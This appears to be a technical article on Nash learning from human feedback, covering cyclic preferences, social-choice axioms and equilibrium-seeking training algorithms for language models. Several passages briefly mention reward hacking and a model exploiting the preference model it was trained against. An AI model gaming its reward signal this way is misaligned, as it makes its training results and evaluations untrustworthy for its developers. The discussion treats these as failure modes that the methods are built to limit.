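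People's votes on language models suggest a clear winner at the top and some cycles lower down. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, GPT-4 beat each of the other models that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected from an early dataset. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three of the lower-ranked models in a set of 33,000 conversations and 20 models. But these votes pool many different prompts, and NLHF depends on preferences between responses to the same prompt. Measuring cycles in those preferences takes several raters for each pair among three or more responses, whereas most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT had one rater each. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built artificial cyclic data to test a method, by judging each pair of responses on a different quality,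 such as honesty or helpfulness.

Developers often use a language model as the judge instead of people, and more measurements of cycles are available for these judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgements formed cycles at a rate of 4.7%, Llama-4's at 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's at 15.3%. Newer judges probably do better, since *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in the more capable of its 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions.

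Many of these cycles are errors rather than disagreements. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces them partly to position bias, a tendency to favour the response shown in a particular place, and found that showing each pair in both orders reduces the cycles. Others may resemble the cycles of a divided population. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model may switch between several consistent rankings, which produce a cycle only when its choices are pooled. The preference game treats all these cycles alike, so the equilibrium policy will mix over one caused by position bias just as it would over one caused by a real difference of opinion.

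### The axioms

Voting theorists often judge a rule by general conditions, called axioms, instead of by its results in particular elections. Maximal lotteries satisfy several axioms that other rules rarely satisfy together.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, they would also choose it together. Suppose the same policy is an equilibrium policy for users in Europe and for users in Asia. The margins in the combined group are a weighted average of the margins in the two groups, so if no rival beats the policy in either group, no rival beats it in the combined group.

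Agenda-consistency requires that a lottery over options common to two lists is maximal on both lists if and only if it is maximal on the combined list. Removing responses that an equilibrium policy never produces therefore leaves it an equilibrium policy. Many results, including Arrow's impossibility theorem, show that deterministic rules can hardly satisfy agenda-consistency without giving up something more basic.

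Robustness to clones matters especially for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Two options are clones if they are next to each other in every voter's ranking. Robustness requires that adding a clone of one option not change the probabilities of the others. A stronger condition, composition-consistency, also requires the clones to divide the original option's probability as they would if they were the only options. Suppose the policy produces answer a 30% of the time, b 50% and c 20%, and b is then split into two wordings, the first of which 60% of users prefer. Because a majority prefers the first wording, it gets the whole 50%, and a and c keep their shares. Reward-based training, which in effect ranks responses by the Borda rule, is not robust to clones.

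Real paraphrases are rarely exact clones, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding even a very close approximation to a clone can change the lottery. Suppose x beats y by 51 to 49, so the policy always produces x. Now add x′, a slightly different wording of x. Suppose 2% of users rank x above y and y above x′, 49% rank both wordings above y, and 49% rank both below y. Suppose also that 51% of all users prefer x′ to x. Then x beats y, y beats x′, and x′ beats x, each by 51 to 49. The policy now produces each response a third of the time, so adding a slight rewording of x has raised the probability of y from zero to a third. The same thing happens with even smaller margins.

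Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and that the maximal lottery is the only randomised rule that does. They assume an unlimited supply of possible options and a rule that changes continuously with the voters' preferences, almost always gives a single lottery, and respects a lone voter's choice between two options. Brandl and Brandt extend the theorem to elections with a finite number of voters and show that other rules can also satisfy both consistency conditions if the supply of options is finite.

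With only two options, as in the 51 to 49 case, the theorem's two conditions already force majority rule. Anyone who wants to give the 49% a share has to reject one of them, most naturally composition-consistency. For example, producing a randomly chosen user's favourite response gives the 49% their share and is population-consistent and robust to clones. But it lets only the users who like b best decide how to word it, even if most of the others would prefer a different wording. That seems a minor drawback to someone who cares about minorities, so the theorem is a weaker argument for maximal lotteries than its uniqueness result suggests.

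### Should chance decide what a user is told?

Many people would object to a rule that leaves the answer to chance, because two users with the same question may get different answers when neither deserves the better one more. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, though the ancient Athenians chose many of their officials by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy.

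One reply is that the rule randomises only when the majority has no consistent view. If most users prefer the correct answer to a factual question over each of the alternatives, that answer is the Condorcet winner, and the unpenalised policy always gives it. Even when the policy randomises, it tends to use few options. Brandl and colleagues report an average of fewer than four in simulations with up to 30 options. Language models already draw their responses at random, so NLHF changes the probabilities rather than introducing chance.

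Another reply is that the choices are repeated. People who dislike risk may reasonably refuse a lottery over a decision that happens once, but accept one for choices that recur, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song a radio station plays next. A language model answers huge numbers of prompts, and from the developer's side a lottery divides users among responses, though this is less reassuring to someone who asks a single question about a serious illness.

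The fact that every fixed response loses to some other response also doesn't justify the lottery, because every response the lottery produces loses to another one too. In the cycle of a, b and c, always producing b is better than the equilibrium policy when both are judged after the draw. If the policy always produces b, a majority of 60% would rather have had a. Under the equilibrium policy, the majority who would rather have had another response is 75% when it produces a, 60% when it produces b and 65% when it produces c, or 65.5% on average.

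The advantage of the lottery appears when we judge the policy as a whole. If a developer whose model always produces b switched everyone to a, 60% of users would welcome the change. Under the equilibrium policy, switching to any single response would please at most half of users, averaged over the mixture of responses they now receive. This stability matters most to someone choosing a policy for a whole population. A user who wants the best available answer to one question has less reason to value it.

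## Algorithms that approximate the equilibrium

The algorithms approach the equilibrium policy in steps. Each step compares the model's responses with an opponent's and makes the winning responses more probable. The algorithms differ in which opponent they use and in how far each step moves the policy.

A natural measure of progress is exploitability, the largest average margin that any permitted rival has over the policy. In the earlier cycle, a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 65% and c beats a 75%. A policy that always plays b has an exploitability of 0.2, because a wins 60% of the time and loses 40%. If the policy plays all three equally often, its best rival is c, which wins 53.3% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.067. Exploitability is zero for the equilibrium without a penalty, which plays a 30% of the time, b 50% and c 20%.

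### Why self-play can circle the equilibrium

In self-play, the model's opponent is itself. The simplest version replaces the policy at each step with the best response to it. If the policy starts by always playing a, the best responses are c, then b, then a again, and training never settles. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the preference game to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They reject this greedy update because each new policy may be very different from the last, as in this cycle.

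Smaller steps seem an obvious cure. The multiplicative weights update, also known as Hedge, makes

π_{t+1}(x) proportional to π_t(x) · exp(η · p(x ≻ π_t)),

where π_t is the policy after t steps and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy plays a, b and c equally often and η is 1. Their win rates against it are 45%, 51.7% and 53.3%, so the new policy plays them 31.7%, 33.9% and 34.4% of the time. The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy has risen from 0.0690 to 0.0696. The step gave c more probability because c does well against an even mixture, but the equilibrium plays c only 20% of the time.

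In a cycle like this one, the equilibrium policy uses all three responses and ties with every other policy. The responses it plays therefore have an average win rate of exactly 1/2 against π_t, and the update multiplies their probabilities by a factor whose logarithm averages η/2. The update then divides all the probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to one, and the logarithm of that factor is always more than η/2 unless every response does equally well. Each step therefore moves the policy further from the equilibrium, and it spirals slowly outward.

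The average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* proves that the exploitability of the average of T policies falls in proportion to 1/√T if η is chosen to suit T. The average policy also approaches the equilibrium in the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, uses the average during training as well, since each new policy is the best response to the mixture of all earlier ones.

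For language models, this average takes a lot of storage. To serve the average of 1,000 policies, a developer would have to keep 1,000 models and pick one at random for each response. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 copies of a model with seven billion parameters take up 14 terabytes. Averaging the parameters gives a single model, but its probabilities generally differ from the average of the original models' probabilities. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) prefers last-iterate convergence because the equilibrium's guarantees then apply to the model that training produces.

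### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD for this purpose (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the multiplicative weights update). It uses the KL penalty to draw the policy inwards. Each step has three parts:

1. Form a geometric mixture m_t of the current policy and the reference policy, with m_t(x) proportional to π_t(x)^(1−ηλ) · π_ref(x)^(ηλ).
2. Find the win rate p(x ≻ m_t) of each response against this mixture.
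3. Make π_{t+1}(x) proportional to m_t(x) · exp(η · p(x ≻ m_t)).

A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so a response that either policy almost never produces stays rare in the mixture. The weight on the reference policy is ηλ, so a heavier penalty or a larger step moves the mixture closer to the reference policy.

The table shows one step on the same cycle, with λ = 0.1, η = 1 and a reference policy that plays the three responses equally often. These values of λ and η give the mixture exponents of 0.9 and 0.1.

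| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Mixture with the reference policy | 57.6% | 30.9% | 11.5% |
| Win rate against the mixture | 50.2% | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| New policy | 57.7% | 29.6% | 12.7% |
| Equilibrium at λ = 0.1 | 23.8% | 43.9% | 32.3% |

The policy plays a too often, and the share of c rises because c beats a. The share of b falls slightly for now, even though the equilibrium plays b most. It will recover once c is common enough, because b beats c. The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

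### How fast Nash-MD converges

Munos and colleagues prove that every step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηλ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is the equilibrium policy of the game with the KL penalty. The first term shrinks the remaining distance by a fraction ηλ, and the second is an error from taking a step of finite size. With a fixed learning rate, the bound never falls below 2η/λ. Nash-MD does not stop exactly at π* in that case, because it measures win rates against the mixture and not against the policy itself. The learning rate therefore has to fall over time. If it is 2/(λ(t + 2)) at step t, the two terms balance and

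KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(λ²(T + 1)).

The proof combines two inequalities. One follows from the definition of the mixture:

KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ηλ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ηλ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − ηλ · KL(m_t ‖ π_ref).

The other is a standard bound for multiplicative updates:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ m_t) + η · (1/2 − p(π* ≻ m_t)) + 2η².

Substituting the first into the second leaves the claimed bound plus η times

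1/2 − [p(π* ≻ m_t) − λ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)].

The term in square brackets is the payoff of π* against m_t in the penalised game. An equilibrium policy gets at least 1/2 against any opponent, so the whole expression is at most zero and can be dropped. The argument works because Nash-MD starts each update from the same policy it plays against.

At λ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1), which takes about 80,000 steps to reach 0.01. At a divergence of 0.01, the win rates of π_T and π* against any rival differ by at most about seven percentage points. The bound is no use for roughly the first 160 steps, because the divergence before training, KL(π* ‖ π_ref), is already at most 1/(2λ), here 5. This limit holds because the equilibrium policy's win rate against the reference policy, minus its KL penalty, is at least 1/2. Halving λ quadruples the number of steps, and at λ = 0.008, the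 value Munos and colleagues used for their language models, reaching 0.01 takes 12.5 million.

These are worst-case figures, and actual progress can be much faster. In the worked example, the inequality for a single step only guarantees a divergence below 2.3, while the true value was 0.26. However, each step in the theorem updates the probability of every possible response exactly, using exact win rates, which is impossible when training a language model.

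Online mirror descent, the standard method that Nash-MD modifies, starts each update from the same mixture as Nash-MD but measures win rates against the current policy, p(x ≻ π_t). The difference is small in a single step. In the example, the win rates become 50.5%, 45.5% and 60.5%, and no probability in the new policy changes by more than 0.2 percentage points. The difference matters for the theory because the usual analysis of online mirror descent covers only the average policy. Munos and colleagues cite a later proof that the last policy also converges, at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response it can produce. That probability is extremely small for a language model, and the bound for Nash-MD does not contain it.

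### From the exact update to a language model

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters a little after each batch of sampled responses. The algorithm draws a prompt, a response x from the current policy and a response y from the mixture. It then changes the parameters in the direction that raises log π(x), multiplied by

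p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 − λ · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

Suppose the preference model gives x a 70% chance of beating y, λ is 0.1, and the policy already produces x twice as often as the reference policy. The multiplier is 0.2 − 0.069 = 0.131, so x becomes more probable. The multiplier would reach zero if the policy produced x about 7.4 times as often as the reference policy. If people are available to judge responses during training, their choices can replace the preference model's estimate, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

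Sampling from the mixture is awkward because its probabilities have to add up to one over all possible responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix one token at a time. They run both models on the text so far, average their log-probabilities for the next token, and draw the token from the result. This rescales the probabilities separately at every token, so whole responses do not have quite the probabilities that the theorem assumes. Munos and colleagues do not analyse the effect of this difference. They also take one gradient step where the theorem requires solving for the best new policy, and they set the weight of the reference policy in the mixture separately from η and λ. A weight of zero gives self-play, since the opponent is then the current policy. If the weight is one, the opponent is the reference policy, and the model learns a best response to it, which other policies may be able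 to exploit. Intermediate weights worked best in their experiments.

A second version, Nash-EMA, uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the model's past parameters. This imitates fictitious play with one extra model instead of hundreds, but it has no convergence theorem because averaging parameters only roughly averages policies.

### Simpler losses

Later methods avoid the mixture, the policy gradient or both, and train on a loss that resembles the one in DPO. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), introduced in 2023, is one such loss. For a pair in which w won and l lost, it is

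[log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − 1/(2λ)]².

IPO was designed for a fixed set of comparisons, from which it learns a best response to the policy that wrote the responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied the case where the current policy writes both responses and a preference model picks the winner. It proved that the IPO loss is stationary in this case only at the equilibrium policy of the penalised game, and that its gradient equals that of self-play on average. The gradient may be less noisy than that of self-play because the loss adjusts the probabilities of both responses.

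Suppose there are only two responses, x and y, and x beats y 70% of the time. The loss pulls the difference between the log-ratios towards 1/(2λ) in 70% of comparisons and towards −1/(2λ) in the rest, so it is lowest when the difference equals the average, 0.2/λ. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, then at λ = 0.1 the trained policy produces x 88% of the time, exactly as in the equilibrium. The DPO loss, trained online in the same way, pushes the probability of x above 99.9%. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two responses, online DPO has the same equilibrium only if users are evenly split.

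Online IPO has the right stationary point, but it is still self-play, and training is not guaranteed to reach that point. Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which draws the responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for the opponent.

Other methods work in a few large rounds. In each round the model writes responses to many prompts, a judge compares them, and the model trains on the results before writing new ones. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) fits the policy to the judged pairs to approximate an exact multiplicative update. With N examples, the squared error of each round's fit shrinks roughly as 1/N. The convergence proof applies to the average policy, although in practice the model improved from round to round. The version trained in the experiments is further from the theory. According to *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language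 Model Alignment*, it used the ordinary DPO loss, and its training data included responses written by GPT-4.

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the method of that same paper, deals with each response separately instead of in pairs. The model writes K responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares them all with one another to estimate the win rate p̂(x) of each. The next policy minimises the average of

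[log(π(x)/π_t(x)) − η · (p̂(x) − 1/2)]².

This is the multiplicative weights update with its scaling factor replaced by a constant. The replacement makes little difference when steps are small. In the first example of self-play above, the logarithm of the exact factor is 0.5006, and SPPO would use 0.5. The loss raises the probability of any response that wins more than half the time and lowers the probability of the others. DPO and IPO control only the gap between the winner and loser in a pair, so they can widen it by making the loser much less likely without making the winner any more likely.

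SPPO keeps each policy close to the previous round's policy but does not penalise distance from the original reference policy. Its theorem covers the average of the policies, but developers use the last one. In a cycle such as that of a, b and c, an exact version of its update would spiral outwards, though this may not show within a handful of rounds. *S-SPPO* (2026) found a more immediate problem, which arises when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean the same thing. The loss then forces their probabilities apart, and the policy can degenerate. The paper's remedy is to soften the judge's preferences on such pairs and keep the model's internal representations of different responses distinct.

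Hu and colleagues use a related method, iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which approximates online mirror descent by fitting pairs of responses. Its loss keeps the new policy close to both the previous policy and the reference policy. According to Hu and colleagues, staying close to the previous policy keeps training stable, and staying close to the reference policy limits reward hacking.

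### Looking one step ahead

Self-play goes wrong because each step uses win rates against the current policy, which the step then changes. Extragradient methods correct for this by taking a trial step first. They measure win rates against the trial policy, then return to the original policy and use those win rates to take the real step.

Suppose the starting policy again plays a, b and c equally often, with η = 1 and no KL penalty. The trial step is the naive step, which gives 31.7%, 33.9% and 34.4%. Against this trial policy, the win rates of a, b and c are 44.8%, 52.0% and 52.8%, so b now does nearly as well as c. Updating the starting policy with these win rates makes the policy spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it. The equilibrium's KL divergence from the policy falls from 0.0690 to 0.0683, whereas the naive step increased it to 0.0696.

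The trial step doubles the number of comparisons. Optimistic methods avoid this by using the previous step's win rates to form the trial policy, assuming that these have not changed much. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the optimistic version of multiplicative weights for the game without a KL penalty. It compares the method's guarantee with those of earlier methods, including EGPO, an extragradient method from 2025. The table shows how many more steps each method needs to halve the exploitability.

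| Method | Steps to reach half the exploitability | Policy covered | One gradient step per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | four times as many | average | yes |
| SPPO | four times as many | average | no |
| EGPO | twice as many | last | yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | a fixed number more | last | yes |

The last row describes linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. It begins only after an initial phase in which the policy may still oscillate. An analysis from 2020 had already proved this for games with a single equilibrium, but its bounds were very large. With three responses and a smallest equilibrium probability of 0.2, as in the cycle here, the older bound on the initial phase contains a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The corresponding factor in the new bound is 1/0.2⁶, or 15,625. Both bounds contain other factors,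 but the new one does not grow exponentially as the smallest probability falls. The bound improves because Chen and colleagues show that when a response's probability becomes tiny, it grows back exponentially and so does not stay tiny for long.

The theorem requires an equilibrium with full support, which gives every possible response some probability. That holds in a cycle of three but hardly ever for a language model. A response of random characters loses to every sensible answer, so no equilibrium of the unpenalised game uses it. A Condorcet winner also rules out full support, because it takes all the probability. Even with full support, the smallest probability among a million responses is at most one in a million, and the guaranteed rate falls with the cube of that probability. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that, without such conditions, the last policy of optimistic multiplicative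 weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions per player. The theorem is good evidence that the KL penalty is not essential for last-iterate convergence, but it gives little indication of how many steps a real model needs.

### Nash Prox and the moving target

Most of these proofs assume that the algorithm can set the probability of each response separately. In a neural network, however, changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses self-play for policies of this kind. It shows that the self-play gradient is identical to that of online IPO on every sampled pair, apart from scaling and the clipping of extreme values, so its results cover both methods.

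They prove that the last policy converges if the KL penalty is heavy enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. The condition arises because the best response changes whenever the current policy does, and it can change a lot when the penalty is light. Suppose the reference policy plays a, b and c equally often. With a light penalty of λ = 0.008, the best response to an even mixture plays c 89% of the time. If the opponent shifts slightly, to 30%, 35% and 35%, the best response plays c only 50% of the time. With a heavier penalty of λ = 0.1, the same shift reduces c from 44% to 40%.

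Raising λ would steady the target but would also change the equilibrium, keeping the final model closer to the reference policy. Tiapkin and colleagues instead use a proximal point method, which adds a second KL penalty towards a recent copy of the policy. They run self-play until it has nearly solved this easier game, replace the copy with the new policy, and repeat. When the policy stops changing, it matches its copy and the second penalty vanishes, so the procedure settles at the equilibrium of the original game. If the second penalty has ten times the weight of the first, the bound on the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 5% per round, halving in 14 rounds. A larger weight makes each round easier to solve but requires more rounds.

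The resulting theorem does not require a minimum value of λ. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the exploitability of the penalised game to ε grows roughly as 1/ε² for a single prompt and as 1/ε⁴ in general. The guarantee also includes an error term that depends on how well the network can represent the policies involved.

Nash Prox is the practical version. Its loss is like that of online IPO, but it measures the log-ratios partly against the reference policy and partly against the recent copy. The copy's parameters are a moving average of the model's, so it follows the model gradually without separate rounds. This requires keeping one more model in memory. For Nash-MD and EGPO, Tiapkin and colleagues estimated around 1,000 hours of GPU time per configuration with existing code, and left both out of their language-model experiments. The main bottleneck for Nash-MD was sampling from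 the mixture.

In an artificial game with random preferences, Nash Prox reached a lower exploitability than online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. The other three methods all got worse at some points during training, and online DPO diverged. This supports the diagnosis, but Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether self-play itself needs the condition on λ or only their proof does. When the algorithm can set each probability freely, a similar method converges without the condition. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* offers some support for staying close to the previous policy, which is necessary, as far as its authors know, for the last policy to converge exponentially fast under general preferences.

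### Responses that the model never tries

Knowing the win rates is a further assumption in most of these results. During training, a model learns about a response only if someone compares it, and most methods compare responses that the model itself has written. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show how badly this can fail. They construct a game in which INPO, using n samples in each of T rounds, remains exploitable by at least a constant amount with probability 1 − δ, as long as

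4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4λ)).

At λ = 0.1, the right-hand side is too small for the result to matter. At λ = 0.008 and δ = 0.1, INPO has a 90% chance of making no meaningful progress in the first 900 billion samples. Nan and colleagues used a default of λ = 0.0025 in their experiments, at which e^(1/(4λ)) is about 10⁴³.

The exponential comes from the factor exp(p(x ≻ π*)/λ) in the formula for the equilibrium policy. At a small λ, this factor can be so large that the equilibrium relies on a response that the reference policy almost never writes. A model that samples only from itself will not find such a response by chance. The step bound for Nash-MD grows only as 1/λ² because that theorem assumes known win rates for all responses, including those the model has never written. Nan and colleagues' game is a worst case, and an ordinary prompt probably has many good responses that the reference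 policy already writes fairly often. But the result rules out any general guarantee that repeated self-play will explore enough.

Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy, the explorer, whose only task is to find informative comparisons. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. ENPO collects pairs of responses, one from an earlier version of the model and one from the explorer. It estimates the win rate of each by comparing it with fresh responses from the current model.
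2. It fits the next policy to the mirror descent update that these win rates imply. An extra term rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses probable, which prevents it from moving too far.
3. It chooses a new explorer. This is the policy whose responses would best reveal a disagreement between the new model and some alternative that the comparisons so far have not settled.

In the preference game, a rival that exploits the model may use responses quite unlike the model's own, so the explorer looks for poorly understood opponents as well as good answers. Nan and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the best policy found so far, summed over T rounds, grows only about as fast as √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/λ. The average per round therefore falls towards zero.

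ENPO needs a large number of comparisons. The hundredth round alone takes about a million, because ENPO re-estimates the win rate of every response it has collected. Searching over all policies for the best explorer is also impractical for a language model. A variant called BENPO reduces the growth to log T, but it has to solve a complete preference game in every round. Nan and colleagues used a third version, DENPO, for their experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model. It keeps the extra term and approximates the explorer with little computation. The theorem does not cover DENPO, but DENPO tolerated larger steps than INPO did.

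Developers who have a fixed set of comparisons cannot ask for the ones that are missing. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that, with n comparisons and a KL penalty, the error in the penalised game shrinks roughly as 1/n, where earlier results gave 1/√n. Ignoring constants, ten times as much data then reduces the error by a factor of ten instead of about three. The penalty makes the best response change smoothly with the estimated win rates, so the error in the result depends on the square of the small errors in those estimates. A lighter penalty weakens this effect, makes self-play less stable and makes good responses harder to find. The guarantees are therefore weakest at the values of λ that leave the model most free to follow users' preferences.

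## What experiments with trained models show

Most experiments on NLHF measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses to another model's. A high win rate suggests that training improved the model, but it does not show that the model reached the equilibrium, because a policy that beats one opponent may lose to another. The judge is usually a language model, so the win rates measure its preferences rather than those of a population of human users.

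### The first comparison with RLHF

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared 14 models in pairs, including the starting model. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model much larger than the preference model used in training. Each win rate came from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Against the RLHF baseline, the best Nash-MD model won 59.8% of comparisons, the self-play model won 48.9%, and a model trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8%. The self-play result is within the margin of error of 50%, so it doesn't count as a loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey from October 2026, still cites the 59.8% when it introduces NLHF.

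Munos and colleagues say that they did not set out to show that one method is better. The RLHF baseline learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, so a difference in quality between the reward and preference models may explain part of the gap. The winner was also the best of six Nash-MD models, which differed in how much weight the opponent gave to the reference policy. A weight of 0.125 produced the 59.8%, while weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 produced 51.9%, 56.1% and 50.1%. The results do not rise or fall steadily with the weight, which suggests that some of the winner's lead was due to luck in its training run.

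The best Nash-MD model beat all 13 others, but none of them had been trained to beat it, so this is weak evidence that it was near the equilibrium. PaLM 2's preferences put the models in a nearly consistent order. The only cycles involve four models that were all within 1.2 points of a tie with one another. A single score per model could reproduce the rest of the order, so the experiment was a weak test of how NLHF performs when preferences are cyclic. However, averages over many posts could hide cycles among individual summaries.

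Munos and colleagues' own figures count against their suggestion that the model trained against the starting model did badly because it had learned to exploit the preference model. On the training objective, which combines the preference model's win rate with the KL penalty, that model scored 93.3% against the starting model, while the self-play model scored 98.1%. A best response to the starting model would by definition have scored highest. Training apparently failed to find one, so the 14.8% is weak evidence about whether the starting model is a bad opponent to train against.

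### Tests where the equilibrium is known

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a task small enough that they could work out the equilibrium in advance. They asked Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, for its favourite colour, and drew 2,048 comparisons between colours from simulated voters. They trained one copy of the model on these comparisons with RLHF and another with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues.

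| Simulated voters | Equilibrium | Self-play | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rank red > green > blue, three rank blue > red > green | always blue | nearly always blue | nearly always red |
| The same voters, without green | always blue | nearly always blue | nearly always blue |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | a third each | about a third each | always green |

In the first row, 60% of voters prefer blue to red, but red has the higher average win rate because nobody ranks it last. RLHF favours the option with the highest average win rate. Adding green, which is nobody's favourite, switched the RLHF model from blue to red, while the self-play model stayed with blue.

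The result for the cycle is less convincing. The self-play run included a bonus for varied output, and a tenth of each training batch was an even sample of the three colours. Both push the model towards an even split, which is also the equilibrium of this cycle. A cycle with an uneven equilibrium, such as the one with 30%, 50% and 20%, would have been a better test. The other two results do not have this problem, because the model settled on blue despite the push towards variety.

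Tiapkin and colleagues measured exploitability directly only in an artificial game with a fixed list of actions and win rates generated from random matrices, which let them compute the best rival exactly. Over 25 runs of this game, Nash Prox did best and online DPO diverged.

They then trained Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, using a small Gemma 2 model as the judge. A larger Gemma 3 model compared the results on new prompts:

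| Win rate of | against the starting model | against online IPO | against online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 56.3% | 53.4% |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | 52.8% | – |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | – | 47.2% |

The starting model is too weak an opponent to separate the three methods. In direct comparisons, Nash Prox wins by a small but statistically clear margin. Online DPO comes second, ahead of online IPO, even though online IPO aims at the equilibrium and online DPO generally does not. Online DPO also failed completely in the artificial game, so these win rates are a poor measure of how close a model is to the equilibrium.

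The judge's comparisons do not include the KL penalty, so a policy that has moved further from the reference policy can beat the equilibrium policy. The win rates alone therefore cannot show whether Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium or just moved further from the reference policy.

### Where the gains come from

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the chip-design company Synopsys, gives the most detailed account of what such training does to a general-purpose model. It independently re-implements the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. The runs date from 2024 and use old models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

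Training used about 64,000 prompts, divided among three rounds. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and GPT-4o added a sixth and rated all six on a scale from 0 to 6. The model then learned from pairs with clearly different ratings. In the final test, GPT-4o acted as judge and compared the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which are statistically corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

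| | Llama: win rate | Llama: characters per answer | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| DPO on fixed data | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 1,464 |

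Both models improved in every round, and the small Llama model overtook one with nearly nine times as many parameters. But GPT-4o wrote some of the training examples, rated all of them, and was both judge and opponent in the test. The study cites research in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output, with an average bias score of about 24%. When a larger Llama model rated the examples instead, the small Llama model gained 62% as much, though GPT-4o still judged the test. Mistral's answers became more than five times as long, and nobody has checked whether the length correction works for answers that long.

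Much of the gain came from having GPT-4o's responses among the candidates, rather than from self-play. In a separate set of runs, leaving them out reduced Llama's win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, which removed more than half of the improvement over the starting model. Competition among the model's own responses, the part that the theory describes, added about five points. Without the length correction, leaving out GPT-4o's responses made almost no difference.

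Each round also reused some pairs from earlier rounds. Without them, the win rate fell from 44.9% to 35.0% in otherwise matched runs. The drop resembles what can happen in self-play, where policies may circle the equilibrium unless the opponent includes earlier policies. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model slips back into habits that earlier rounds had penalised, which could be ordinary forgetting without any cycle in the preferences.

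All these figures come from single training runs. Changing the learning rate alone moved win rates against an older GPT-4 model by five to ten points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. The study's own versions of SPPO and online DPO ended up slightly worse than the starting model, and the study sensibly draws no conclusions about those methods.

### A judge is not a population

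NLHF is meant for populations that disagree, and the disagreement that matters is the kind that makes preferences cyclic. The ratings in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cannot produce a cycle, because GPT-4o gives each of the six responses one number and the response with the higher number always wins. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training in rounds on a model's own responses than for seeking an equilibrium.

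The same is true of Hu and colleagues' work on image generators. For each prompt, their model drew eight images, and five automatic scorers ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the winner and loser of a training pair. Ranking by average is the Borda rule, with the five scorers as voters. If the scorers' preferences formed a cycle, the average ranks would not show it.

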